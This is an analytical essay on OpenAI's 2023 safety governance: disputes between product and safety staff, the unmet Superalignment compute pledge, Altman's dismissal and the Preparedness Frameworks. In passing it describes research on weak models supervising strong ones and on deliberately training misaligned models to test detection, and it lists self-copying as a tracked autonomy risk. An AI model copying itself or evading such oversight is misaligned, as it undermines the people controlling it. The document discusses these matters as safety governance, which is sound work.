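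The process would have been more reliable if the DSB had decided which models it needed to review. Managers would have had to tell it about every planned release, and any exemption would have been a written DSB decision that Murati could have looked up. Instead, the DSB seems to have learned about models from the people who wanted to launch them. No published account suggests that anyone on the DSB noticed that GPT-4 Turbo was about to bypass the board.

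## Conflict between product and safety staff during 2023

Murati's dispute with Altman over GPT-4 Turbo's review was one of many arguments inside OpenAI that year. Staff disagreed about how fast to release products, how many people should deal with abuse, who should get the company's scarce chips and whether they could believe what managers told them. Several of the people involved took different sides on different questions. Journalists have mostly described a single conflict between people who wanted to sell products and people who feared what the technology might do, but that fits only some of the arguments.

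### The two factions

The best-known account is Hao and Warzel's article in The Atlantic, based on interviews with ten current and former employees. It was published on 19 November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Altman. Hao told Tech Policy Press that week that the division went back to people's reasons for joining OpenAI. Some were excited about building products, while others came because a nonprofit controlled the company and could, if necessary, "slam the brakes on the commercialization".

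According to Hao, the product and safety groups drew opposite lessons from ChatGPT, which drove them apart. The product group now worked for the hottest startup in Silicon Valley and wanted to launch more. The safety group, which overlapped with the people who feared that AI could threaten human survival, wanted to slow down. The leadership also split, with Altman and Brockman pressing for more products while Sutskever grew more worried.

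Hao and Warzel also reported that many members of the alignment team were uncomfortable with how quickly OpenAI had launched GPT-4 and how widely it had built the model into other products, and thought their own safety work had been insufficient. The small trust and safety staff had too much to do. Managers communicated so badly that people learned of a colleague's firing only when they noticed the colleague had vanished from Slack.

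The day after Altman's dismissal, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) reported in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* that some employees saw his drive to make OpenAI the leading AI business as a betrayal of its mission.

Ten people can establish that staff disagreed, but not how many of their several hundred colleagues were on each side. Everyone who spoke to a reporter that week also knew how the year had ended, so they may have remembered ordinary arguments as the build-up to a crisis.

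The people we can name don't fit neatly into the two groups. Leike, who later became the best-known critic of OpenAI's priorities, had worked on the release of ChatGPT. Sutskever had defended GPT-4's safeguards to Kahn when the model launched. Murati ran the product teams, but by her own account she insisted on a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. She also helped decide how many chips the alignment researchers got, and many of them thought it was far too few.

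### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that OpenAI's existing methods wouldn't be enough, because RLHF depends on people judging a model's answers and people can't reliably judge the work of such systems.

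OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it at vast scale to do the rest of the work. Before trusting this system, researchers would search it automatically for bad behaviour and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect them.

Such a plan needs a great deal of computing power, or compute. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), which also reported that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one.

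Farrow and Marantz later wrote in The New Yorker, in a passage quoted by Zvi, that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. They reported that Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but in the spring of 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for an in-house team. "It was a pretty effective retention tool," Leike told them. OpenAI had already lost the staff who founded Anthropic, so it had reason to want a retention tool.

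#### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its planned four years. The following week, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team had never received the promised compute, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with its work.

They said the team got a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for additional chips, called "flex" compute, but managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among the executives who made the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source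 said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%, but he didn't publish a figure for what it did get. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. One researcher said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew and others have repeated the figure, but it comes from the same four people, some of whom may also have spoken to Kahn.

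OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The New Yorker reported that researchers on the team believed OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money, and that OpenAI disputes this. That denial concerns why the team got poor chips and doesn't contradict the figure of 1% to 2%.

#### Why the promise is hard to audit

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, which excluded anything it acquired later. People soon overstated the promise by shortening it to "20% of OpenAI's compute", as the Center for AI Safety did in its newsletter. The word "secured" is vague, because it could mean chips that were already running or capacity that Microsoft had agreed to supply in future years.

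One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever gave the team clear rules for calculating the 20%. The source offered three possible readings, which differ a lot. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
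| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Very little until the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

On the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year was exactly on schedule.

The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, while the promise was for a share of the amount secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's supply had doubled since then, 2% of the new total would be four units in the table, close to the five that an even spread required. Older chips could make the shortfall worse. If the 2% was a count of chips, and everyone else's chips were three times as fast, the team had only about 0.7% of OpenAI's computing power.

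OpenAI had also promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" rather than to one team. It called Superalignment its main bet on basic research but said it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could reasonably count those teams' compute toward the promise.

OpenAI was probably not keeping its promise by May 2024, though a good lawyer could argue that it hadn't yet broken it. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been saving the compute for the fourth year or giving it to other alignment researchers, she could have told him so. The story probably comes from Leike, who spoke to the magazine, and it appears without a reply from Murati. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much compute it had secured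 by July 2023 and how much it has used for alignment in each quarter since.

It is also unclear when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the board failed to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different causes. If the shortage dates from July, OpenAI probably made a promise it couldn't or wouldn't keep, but if it mostly dates from the winter, the team may have suffered because its leader had lost a power struggle.

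### What insiders said under their own names

#### Jan Leike

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, and explained his reasons on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered his most quoted complaint, that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

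These complaints cover different periods. He dated the decline in safety culture to "past years", which would include 2023, but he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for "the past few months", roughly the start of 2024. Quoting his complaint about compute as evidence about the 2023 releases goes beyond what he wrote.

Leike had lost an argument about his own budget, and most heads of research think they deserve more chips. But he knew the team's budget first-hand, and at the time criticism could be expensive. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested equity from former employees who criticised the company. (Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and would fix it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it.)

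Leike also objected to how Altman described the safety teams' views. In February 2024, many employees learned from The Wall Street Journal that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip venture. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams. According to the passage Zvi quotes, Leike sent Altman a message urging him not to falsely suggest that those teams had approved the plan. The suggestion Leike objected to resembles Altman's earlier claim to the board about the GPT-4 features.

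#### Rosie Campbell

Rosie Campbell told the jury in Musk v. Altman that OpenAI became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. By 2024 she was on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. At the end of that year OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. It let members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left. About half of her teammates also left, according to a trial report on SarkariForms.

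Her testimony is strong evidence of what happened to her own team. It is rather general about the broader change of culture, because the reports of it don't include a date for the change or a release that it affected. A company can also start selling products without doing less research if it hires enough people for both.

#### Mira Murati

Murati instead testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times. She said he had pitted executives against one another, undermined her in her job and created chaos. (Bloomberg Government reported that Musk created the chaos, which must be a slip.) Yet when the board dismissed Altman, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

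She described this as a complaint about management, and her testimony against Altman doesn't make her a member of the safety faction. But the complaint also bears on safety, because a safety review is less reliable if managers can't trust what the chief executive tells them about it. McCauley, the former director, testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. If McCauley was right, the problem had spread to managers the board never dealt with.

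Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, or since about the time of ChatGPT's launch. That timing is consistent with Hao's account that ChatGPT divided the company, but Sutskever could have distrusted Altman without fearing the company's products.

### The case for the product side

OpenAI's alignment researchers needed compute, which the company had because of its commercial deals. The 20% pledged to the Superalignment team was a share of computing power that came from Microsoft, which had invested in order to sell products. OpenAI was losing money, so investors were paying for much of the research, and ChatGPT gave them a reason to do so. If the company had refused to sell anything, it would have had very little compute to share with the team.

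OpenAI's lawyers put a version of this argument to Campbell in cross-examination. She accepted that commercial products required large amounts of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is reasonable for her own work on preparing for AGI, which mostly takes people, but less convincing for Superalignment, whose founders wanted vast amounts of compute to run their automated researcher.

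OpenAI also seems to have put more people on alignment during the year. Superalignment absorbed most of the old alignment team, took researchers from elsewhere in the company and advertised for more. It had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. There is no good public count of all the safety staff at the start and end of 2023, so it is hard to tell whether their number grew faster than the rest of the company.

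Many people at OpenAI also thought that releasing products was good for safety. In the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman said he had no regrets about ChatGPT, whose release he regarded as a great public service. Murati had defended iterative deployment on safety grounds since early in the year. Both were executives with products to sell, but the researchers who built ChatGPT told reporters much the same, and there is no reason to think they were all insincere. Hao's division between a commercial faction and a fearful one does not easily account for employees who wanted to release models quickly because they thought it was safer.

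Nobody has published a survey of what OpenAI's staff believed, and their response to Altman's dismissal is a poor substitute. Fortune (2024) described them as "marching in lockstep" to bring him back. Campbell signed the letter calling for his return, but she told the jury she did so because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her signature didn't mean she supported faster releases, and presumably others who signed also had mixed feelings.

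The two sides also disagreed about what safety work was. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". They emphasized testing models in development much more than theories about how to control future ones. Leike's Superalignment team had been working on how to control future models because it assumed there would be no time to solve the problem once it arose. An executive who moved chips from Superalignment to testing the next model could sincerely believe that OpenAI was spending as much on safety as before.

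### Whether a lack of chips means a hurried release

OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and plugins before it created the Superalignment team and made its promise to it, so a later shortage on that team couldn't have affected those releases. Critics often cite the broken promise as evidence that OpenAI rushed its products, but this order of events makes that argument hard to support.

Superalignment's work was separate from the safety testing of new models, including the later releases. OpenAI's announcement described it as "in addition to" the existing effort to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If the team had received every chip it asked for in the autumn of 2023, it could have run larger experiments on how weak models supervise strong ones, but the testing of GPT-4 Turbo would not have been any longer.

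The known weaknesses in OpenAI's release reviews mostly had little to do with how many chips its researchers had. ARC's problem was its limited access to GPT-4, and a chip shortage did not cause Microsoft to skip the Deployment Safety Board in India. The share of chips a company gives its alignment researchers does not determine how long it tests a product before release. It could give them 20% and still launch a product on two weeks' notice.

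OpenAI's executives had made a public commitment to safety research and didn't honour it when chips were scarce, which is some evidence of their priorities. Executives who wouldn't give up chips for safety might also be reluctant to delay a launch for it. But that is only a guess, and chips were scarce for everybody at OpenAI, including the people building products.

The alignment team's discomfort with GPT-4 is better evidence of a hurried release, because it concerns a particular model and comes from people who had worked on its safety, but this evidence is still thin. Hao and Warzel reported it eight months after the launch, without naming the researchers or describing what they wanted to do with more time. Some of the researchers' discomfort was about how widely OpenAI had built GPT-4 into other products, which mostly happened after the launch. The published accounts include no message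 from before 14 March 2023 in which a team member asked OpenAI to wait.

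## The dispute over race signalling and the removal of Sam Altman

In October 2023, a month before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, board member Helen Toner and two co-authors published a paper that compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic. They wrote *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Most of the paper is about how governments can work out what other governments and companies intend to do with AI, but part of one case study is about chatbots.

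### How a costly signal works

A company that cares about safety can publish the same reassuring statement as a company that only wants to look careful. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in connection with war. Kai Quek explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know or intend when others know they have a reason to lie.

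Costly signals are a partial solution. In its summary of the paper, CSET defines them as statements or actions "for which the sender will pay a price" if they back down or break a promise. The price can be political, reputational or financial.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to an AI company. If holding back a chatbot costs $10 million, even a careless company will do it to gain the reputation. If it costs $80 million, a careless company would lose $30 million by waiting, so only a company that values caution itself at more than $30 million will wait. Outsiders can therefore learn whether a company values caution from the $80 million delay but not from the $10 million one, provided they know roughly what the delay cost and what the reputation was worth.

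Imbrie and his co-authors describe four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender pays and whether its later behaviour changes the price:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Can later behaviour change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, for breaking a commitment | Yes | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Building a large testing facility |
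| Instalment costs | Later, over time | No | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Tying hands, which means signalling intent through a public promise, works only if other people can tell when the promise is broken. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its secured compute to alignment, but the wording was so vague that nobody outside the company could prove a breach.

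### The system card and the delayed chatbot

Imbrie and colleagues applied the theory to two decisions by AI companies. One was OpenAI's publication of the GPT-4 system card. The card was well received by researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks. Imbrie and colleagues judged it less successful as a general signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT less than four months earlier had overshadowed it.

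ChatGPT had created a sense of urgency at other technology companies. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews more quickly. The paper also mentioned complaints about copyright, jailbreaks and the working conditions of the people who labelled OpenAI's data. It argued that things a company does for other reasons can obscure the signals it sends on purpose, but it didn't accuse OpenAI of faking its concern for safety.

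The other decision was Anthropic's choice to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a product of similar ability. The paper counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost and said the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused.

This comparison is a little hard on OpenAI, which had also kept a finished model, GPT-4, from the public for more than six months. If Anthropic deserves credit for waiting, OpenAI deserves some too. In the paper, ChatGPT is the difference between the two companies, so the argument depends heavily on whether ChatGPT caused the corner-cutting.

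### Whether ChatGPT started a race

AI companies were competing long before ChatGPT. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Google would reach AGI first. The critical essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* points out that Anthropic's founders had also taken part in this competition. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he left OpenAI. According to Willison in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an AI Arms Race*, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged.

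But companies can race to build models without racing to release them. In November 2022, DeepMind had Sparrow and Anthropic had Claude, but neither company had released its chatbot to the public. If the paper is right about Anthropic, OpenAI hurried to release its chatbot before at least one rival that was deliberately waiting.

ChatGPT then showed that many people wanted a chatbot. Two people with knowledge of the numbers said it had more than 30 million users after two months, a figure Willison considered much more reliable than the popular estimate of 100 million. Google launched a chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", and quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calling the competition "a race to the bottom".

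Google's green lane is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect than the launch of Bard, because it shows a rival changing its safety reviews in response to ChatGPT. Bard came after ChatGPT, but that doesn't prove ChatGPT caused it. Microsoft is also partly responsible, since it launched the new Bing a month before Bard and its chief executive openly said he wanted to make Google dance.

ChatGPT probably brought the race to release forward, perhaps by some months, without starting the underlying competition. Meta had tried releasing a public language model that same November, and some company's model would eventually have become popular. The earlier race is enough to support the paper's claim about corner-cutting. There is less support for the idea that OpenAI could have prevented a race by waiting, since that would have delayed it only until another company launched a popular model.

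### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the revenue it gave up. The delay looks very expensive in hindsight, because it let OpenAI become the household name, but how much it shows about Anthropic's intentions depends on the cost Anthropic expected at the time. OpenAI's staff thought ChatGPT would attract tens of thousands of users at most, and if Anthropic's forecasts for Claude were similar, it may have thought it was giving up very little.

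Delays are also easy to pass off as caution. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a theoretical paper on how AI companies show good intentions, considers how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. A company whose chatbot is unfinished, or that can't afford the chips to run it, can say that it is waiting out of caution. Outsiders likewise have trouble telling whether caution explains the wait for GPT-4.

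The paper argued that Anthropic wanted to promote good norms in the industry, not to recoup its losses through a larger market share. That may be true, but a reputation for restraint also helps a young company hire researchers who worry about AI. Anthropic also didn't make such delays a rule. In 2024 it released Claude 3, which it believed was noticeably ahead of other companies' models on the market. The 2022 delay is some evidence of good intentions, but weaker evidence than the paper suggested.

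### A director's criticism of her own company

Toner wrote the paper as a CSET researcher, and its advice was for policymakers. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes an article from that December in which her co-author, Owen Daniels, used the same theory to discuss President Biden's executive order on AI. The criticism of OpenAI in Toner's paper drew on public events, not on anything confidential she had learned as a director. The board she sat on controlled a nonprofit whose duty was to its mission, so she had no obligation to help sell ChatGPT.

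The objection is that readers can't separate a researcher's work from her role as a director. When a director criticises her own company, they will assume she knows something they don't. She was also praising a direct competitor, and the board was a better place than a think-tank paper to press OpenAI for changes.

Sutskever, who voted with Toner to dismiss Altman a few weeks later, took the objection seriously. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he couldn't recall what her criticism was, only that the article praised Anthropic. He had thought it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and supported the idea at least once.

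The article was defensible as research, and a reader who didn't know that Toner was a director would probably have found it mild. But a director who thinks her company has set off a race should raise that with the chief executive and the rest of the board before publishing it. Sutskever's published testimony doesn't cover whether Toner did.

The argument about Toner's seat mattered because the board was small. After departures earlier in 2023, it had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Altman's opponents needed four votes, which meant Sutskever and all three independent directors. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, they would have had only three. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The threat to Toner's seat may therefore have given the four a reason to act quickly. Sutskever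 agreed that the process was "rushed", but blamed the directors' inexperience.

### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. It said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). Brockman resigned from the company in protest, and Murati became interim chief executive. In a tense call afterwards, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call told the New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality" (quoted in Zvi). Altman doesn't recall this.

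That weekend, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, which would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever didn't know what the obstacles were. Microsoft's right to approve mergers would have been one if it was still in force.

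At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's article and, shortly afterwards, about a possible merger with Anthropic. She also asked about the family ties between Anthropic's founders and a former OpenAI director. The lawyer seemed to be suggesting that Toner favoured Anthropic. Toner may have, but a merger discussed the day after Altman's dismissal is poor evidence of why the directors voted to remove him. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it, so a safety-minded director could consider such a merger without being disloyal.

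By then the board was losing control of the company. Sutskever hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way, but hundreds of them signed a letter demanding that Altman and Brockman return, and Nadella publicly supported Altman. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought she was "definitely" not right that week.

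By 22 November the directors had agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

### What the memo accused Altman of

Toner testified that an approach from Sutskever was a starting point for the dismissal, Global News reported during the trial. After some discussions, the three independent directors asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He compiled the 52-page memo and sent it to them in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Sutskever believed that dismissing Altman was the appropriate response. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

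The first page accuses Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The section on GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) deals most directly with safety review. Other sections, taken alone, suggest a dispute about management. They describe how Altman allegedly set Daniela Amodei against Murati, told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about who would run what, and retaliated after Murati gave him critical feedback.

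Much of the memo was also second-hand. It repeated a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and it didn't occur to him to ask Brockman. The memo named several people the directors might want to speak to, including Bob McGrew, but Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had spoken to them.

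The board should have made those calls before dismissing Altman for dishonesty, but the directors weren't relying only on the memo. Toner had already found that Altman misreported the DSB's approvals for GPT-4, and an employee had told McCauley about the unreviewed test in India. Both discoveries concerned safety review, and neither depended on Murati's screenshots.

### Whether safety was the cause

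Sutskever concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", according to the New Yorker passage in Zvi's article. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman's job entrusted him with humanity's future and that he couldn't be trusted with it. Leike wrote to the board that OpenAI was putting "the product and revenue above all else", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of the investigation. The summary doesn't date his message, so it may not have influenced the vote.

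There is also good evidence that no particular danger prompted the dismissal. The board cited a lack of candour in its announcement. Murati, who supplied most of the memo's screenshots, testified that her concerns were about management. Toner has rejected the popular theory that a technical breakthrough frightened the directors. No published account describes the directors asking Altman to postpone a product and being refused. They dismissed him eleven days after GPT-4 Turbo came out, but did not give its release as a reason.

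Sutskever and some of the directors seem to have feared what an untrustworthy chief executive might do with more powerful systems. They do not seem to have objected to any particular launch.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, oversaw an investigation of what had happened. OpenAI (2023) announced in December that the two had chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale to conduct it. Altman was already running the company again, so a finding against him would have meant a second upheaval within months.

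OpenAI announced the results of WilmerHale's investigation on 8 March 2024. The firm found that Altman's dismissal was a "consequence of a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between him and the old board, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). It also found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

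The findings on the old board were mixed. Taylor told reporters that it had "acted in good faith" but hadn't anticipated some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that the board had also acted without letting Altman answer its concerns. WilmerHale found that the directors had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Best of AI's *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*, a digest of the announcement.

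The finding is compatible with Altman having misled the directors several times, since a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so. The published summary doesn't settle whether he misled them. Headlines overstated the finding by treating it as an acquittal.

#### The missing report

OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. OODA Loop wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted a report, but the New Yorker later found that they had produced nothing in writing and had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

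According to the unofficial summary, six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. The summary adds that the investigators at first didn't contact some key figures and seemed to be looking for clear crimes. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview about the investigation, Farrow said that people inside OpenAI felt things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented".

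Most of these critics are anonymous. Sutskever, who is named, testified that the investigators interviewed him and that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He said he was too far removed by then to judge the investigation itself.

Confidentiality can be reasonable in an inquiry like this, since witnesses may say more if they know their words won't be published. But OpenAI could have released a version of the findings without names, which might have shown how WilmerHale classified Altman's claims about the DSB. If the firm counted a false statement about a safety approval as a matter of trust, its conclusion that product safety wasn't a cause is true mainly because of how it sorted the complaints.

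#### The former directors' answer

Taylor and Summers used the WilmerHale finding to argue against Toner and McCauley in their exchange in The Economist that May. But Toner and McCauley also say that the dismissal was about trust. They disagree with their successors about how much a loss of trust matters at a company whose directors depend on the chief executive for information.

### How a dispute about candour can concern safety

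Suppose an airline dismisses a mechanic for signing inspection records for planes nobody had inspected. The managers may not know whether any of the planes was dangerous. If a lawyer asked whether they had dismissed him over the condition of a particular plane, they could honestly say no. They would still have dismissed him to protect passengers, because the airline can't keep its planes safe with false inspection records.

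OpenAI's directors were in a similar position with the GPT-4 features. They relied on reports of DSB approval to decide whether to step in, so they had reason to object when Altman wrongly told them that the DSB had approved a feature, whether or not they believed the feature was harmful.

This argument covers only some of the accusations. If Altman offered two people the same job, as the memos allege, that was bad management and had no bearing on whether anyone reviewed a model. It might have made directors less willing to believe him about the DSB, but that connection to safety is much weaker. We would need the directors' notes from early November to find out how much each kind of complaint counted, and in particular whether the directors would have dismissed him over the management complaints alone.

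The board's power to dismiss Altman was also the strongest means of enforcing the DSB's reviews. The directors used it once and had to reverse the decision within five days. Toner, who had asked for the DSB's paperwork, and McCauley, who had learned about the test in India, were no longer on the board when Altman came back.

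## Written release rules after 2023 and the launches that tested them

On 18 December 2023, less than four weeks after the board agreed to take Altman back, OpenAI published written rules for deciding which models it could release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers only catastrophic risk, which the company defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. Giving students wrong answers or telling a columnist to leave his wife falls far below that threshold, so the rules would hardly have affected ChatGPT or the new Bing. But they addressed several problems that had come up in disputes about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

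### The framework of December 2023

OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and "model autonomy", which included a model copying itself or doing AI research. Each had four levels. For weapons, a low-risk model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and a medium-risk model gave experts meaningful help in making a known weapon. At the high level, someone who had taken an introductory university course could make one with the model's help, and at the critical level anyone could. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were "speculative".

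Testers would score each model without safeguards and then with them. For the first score, they would fine-tune the model for the misuse in question, which ARC had been unable to do with GPT-4. They would repeat the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi approved of the separate limits for release and further training.

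GPT-4 would probably have passed, since the modest help it gave testers with weapons questions sounds like low or medium risk.

A new Safety Advisory Group would review the test results and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would make the final decision, and the board of directors could reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and chair, and could also decide without them because, as OpenAI put it, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

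### What became public and what became binding

| | Deployment Safety Board | Framework of December 2023 | Framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Unpublished | Four levels in four categories | Two levels in three categories |
| Condition for release | Unpublished | Medium risk or lower, with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Final decision | Unpublished | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive or a person he designates |
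| Role of the directors | Unpublished | Receive documents and may reverse decisions | A committee oversees decisions, and the board may reverse them |
| Outside checks | Evaluations "as appropriate" | Independent audits of test results | Independent tests if OpenAI thinks a release needs them and they are available |

Publishing the rules was an improvement because outsiders who disagreed with a release could now argue about whether the model had crossed a stated threshold, which nobody could do under the DSB.

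OpenAI also promised that directors would receive a monthly report and relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask". Under the new rules, directors should have automatically received the kind of information that Toner had needed to request and McCauley had heard from an employee.

It is less clear whether the safety review became binding. The written limits on release were firm, but the chief executive decided whether a model had met them. The Safety Advisory Group could only advise him, and only the board could overrule him. The board had general power over the company before the framework existed, but most of the directors who had used that power a month before the framework had lost their seats. Directors could now cite a written right to reverse a single release, a much less drastic step than dismissing someone. In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee to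 oversee major releases, according to OpenAI (2025).

Neither version of the framework explains what happened to the DSB. The omission matters because Microsoft had bypassed the DSB in India. The 2023 version mentions distribution partners only as parties OpenAI might alert about a risk, and it sets no rule for a partner that wants to launch first.

### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels, which the company said had played no practical part, and kept High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified those safeguards.

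OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks. It said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations, because the risk didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research and gave safety drills a lower priority. The section on decision-making no longer includes the monthly report or the promise to send documents to the directors without being asked.

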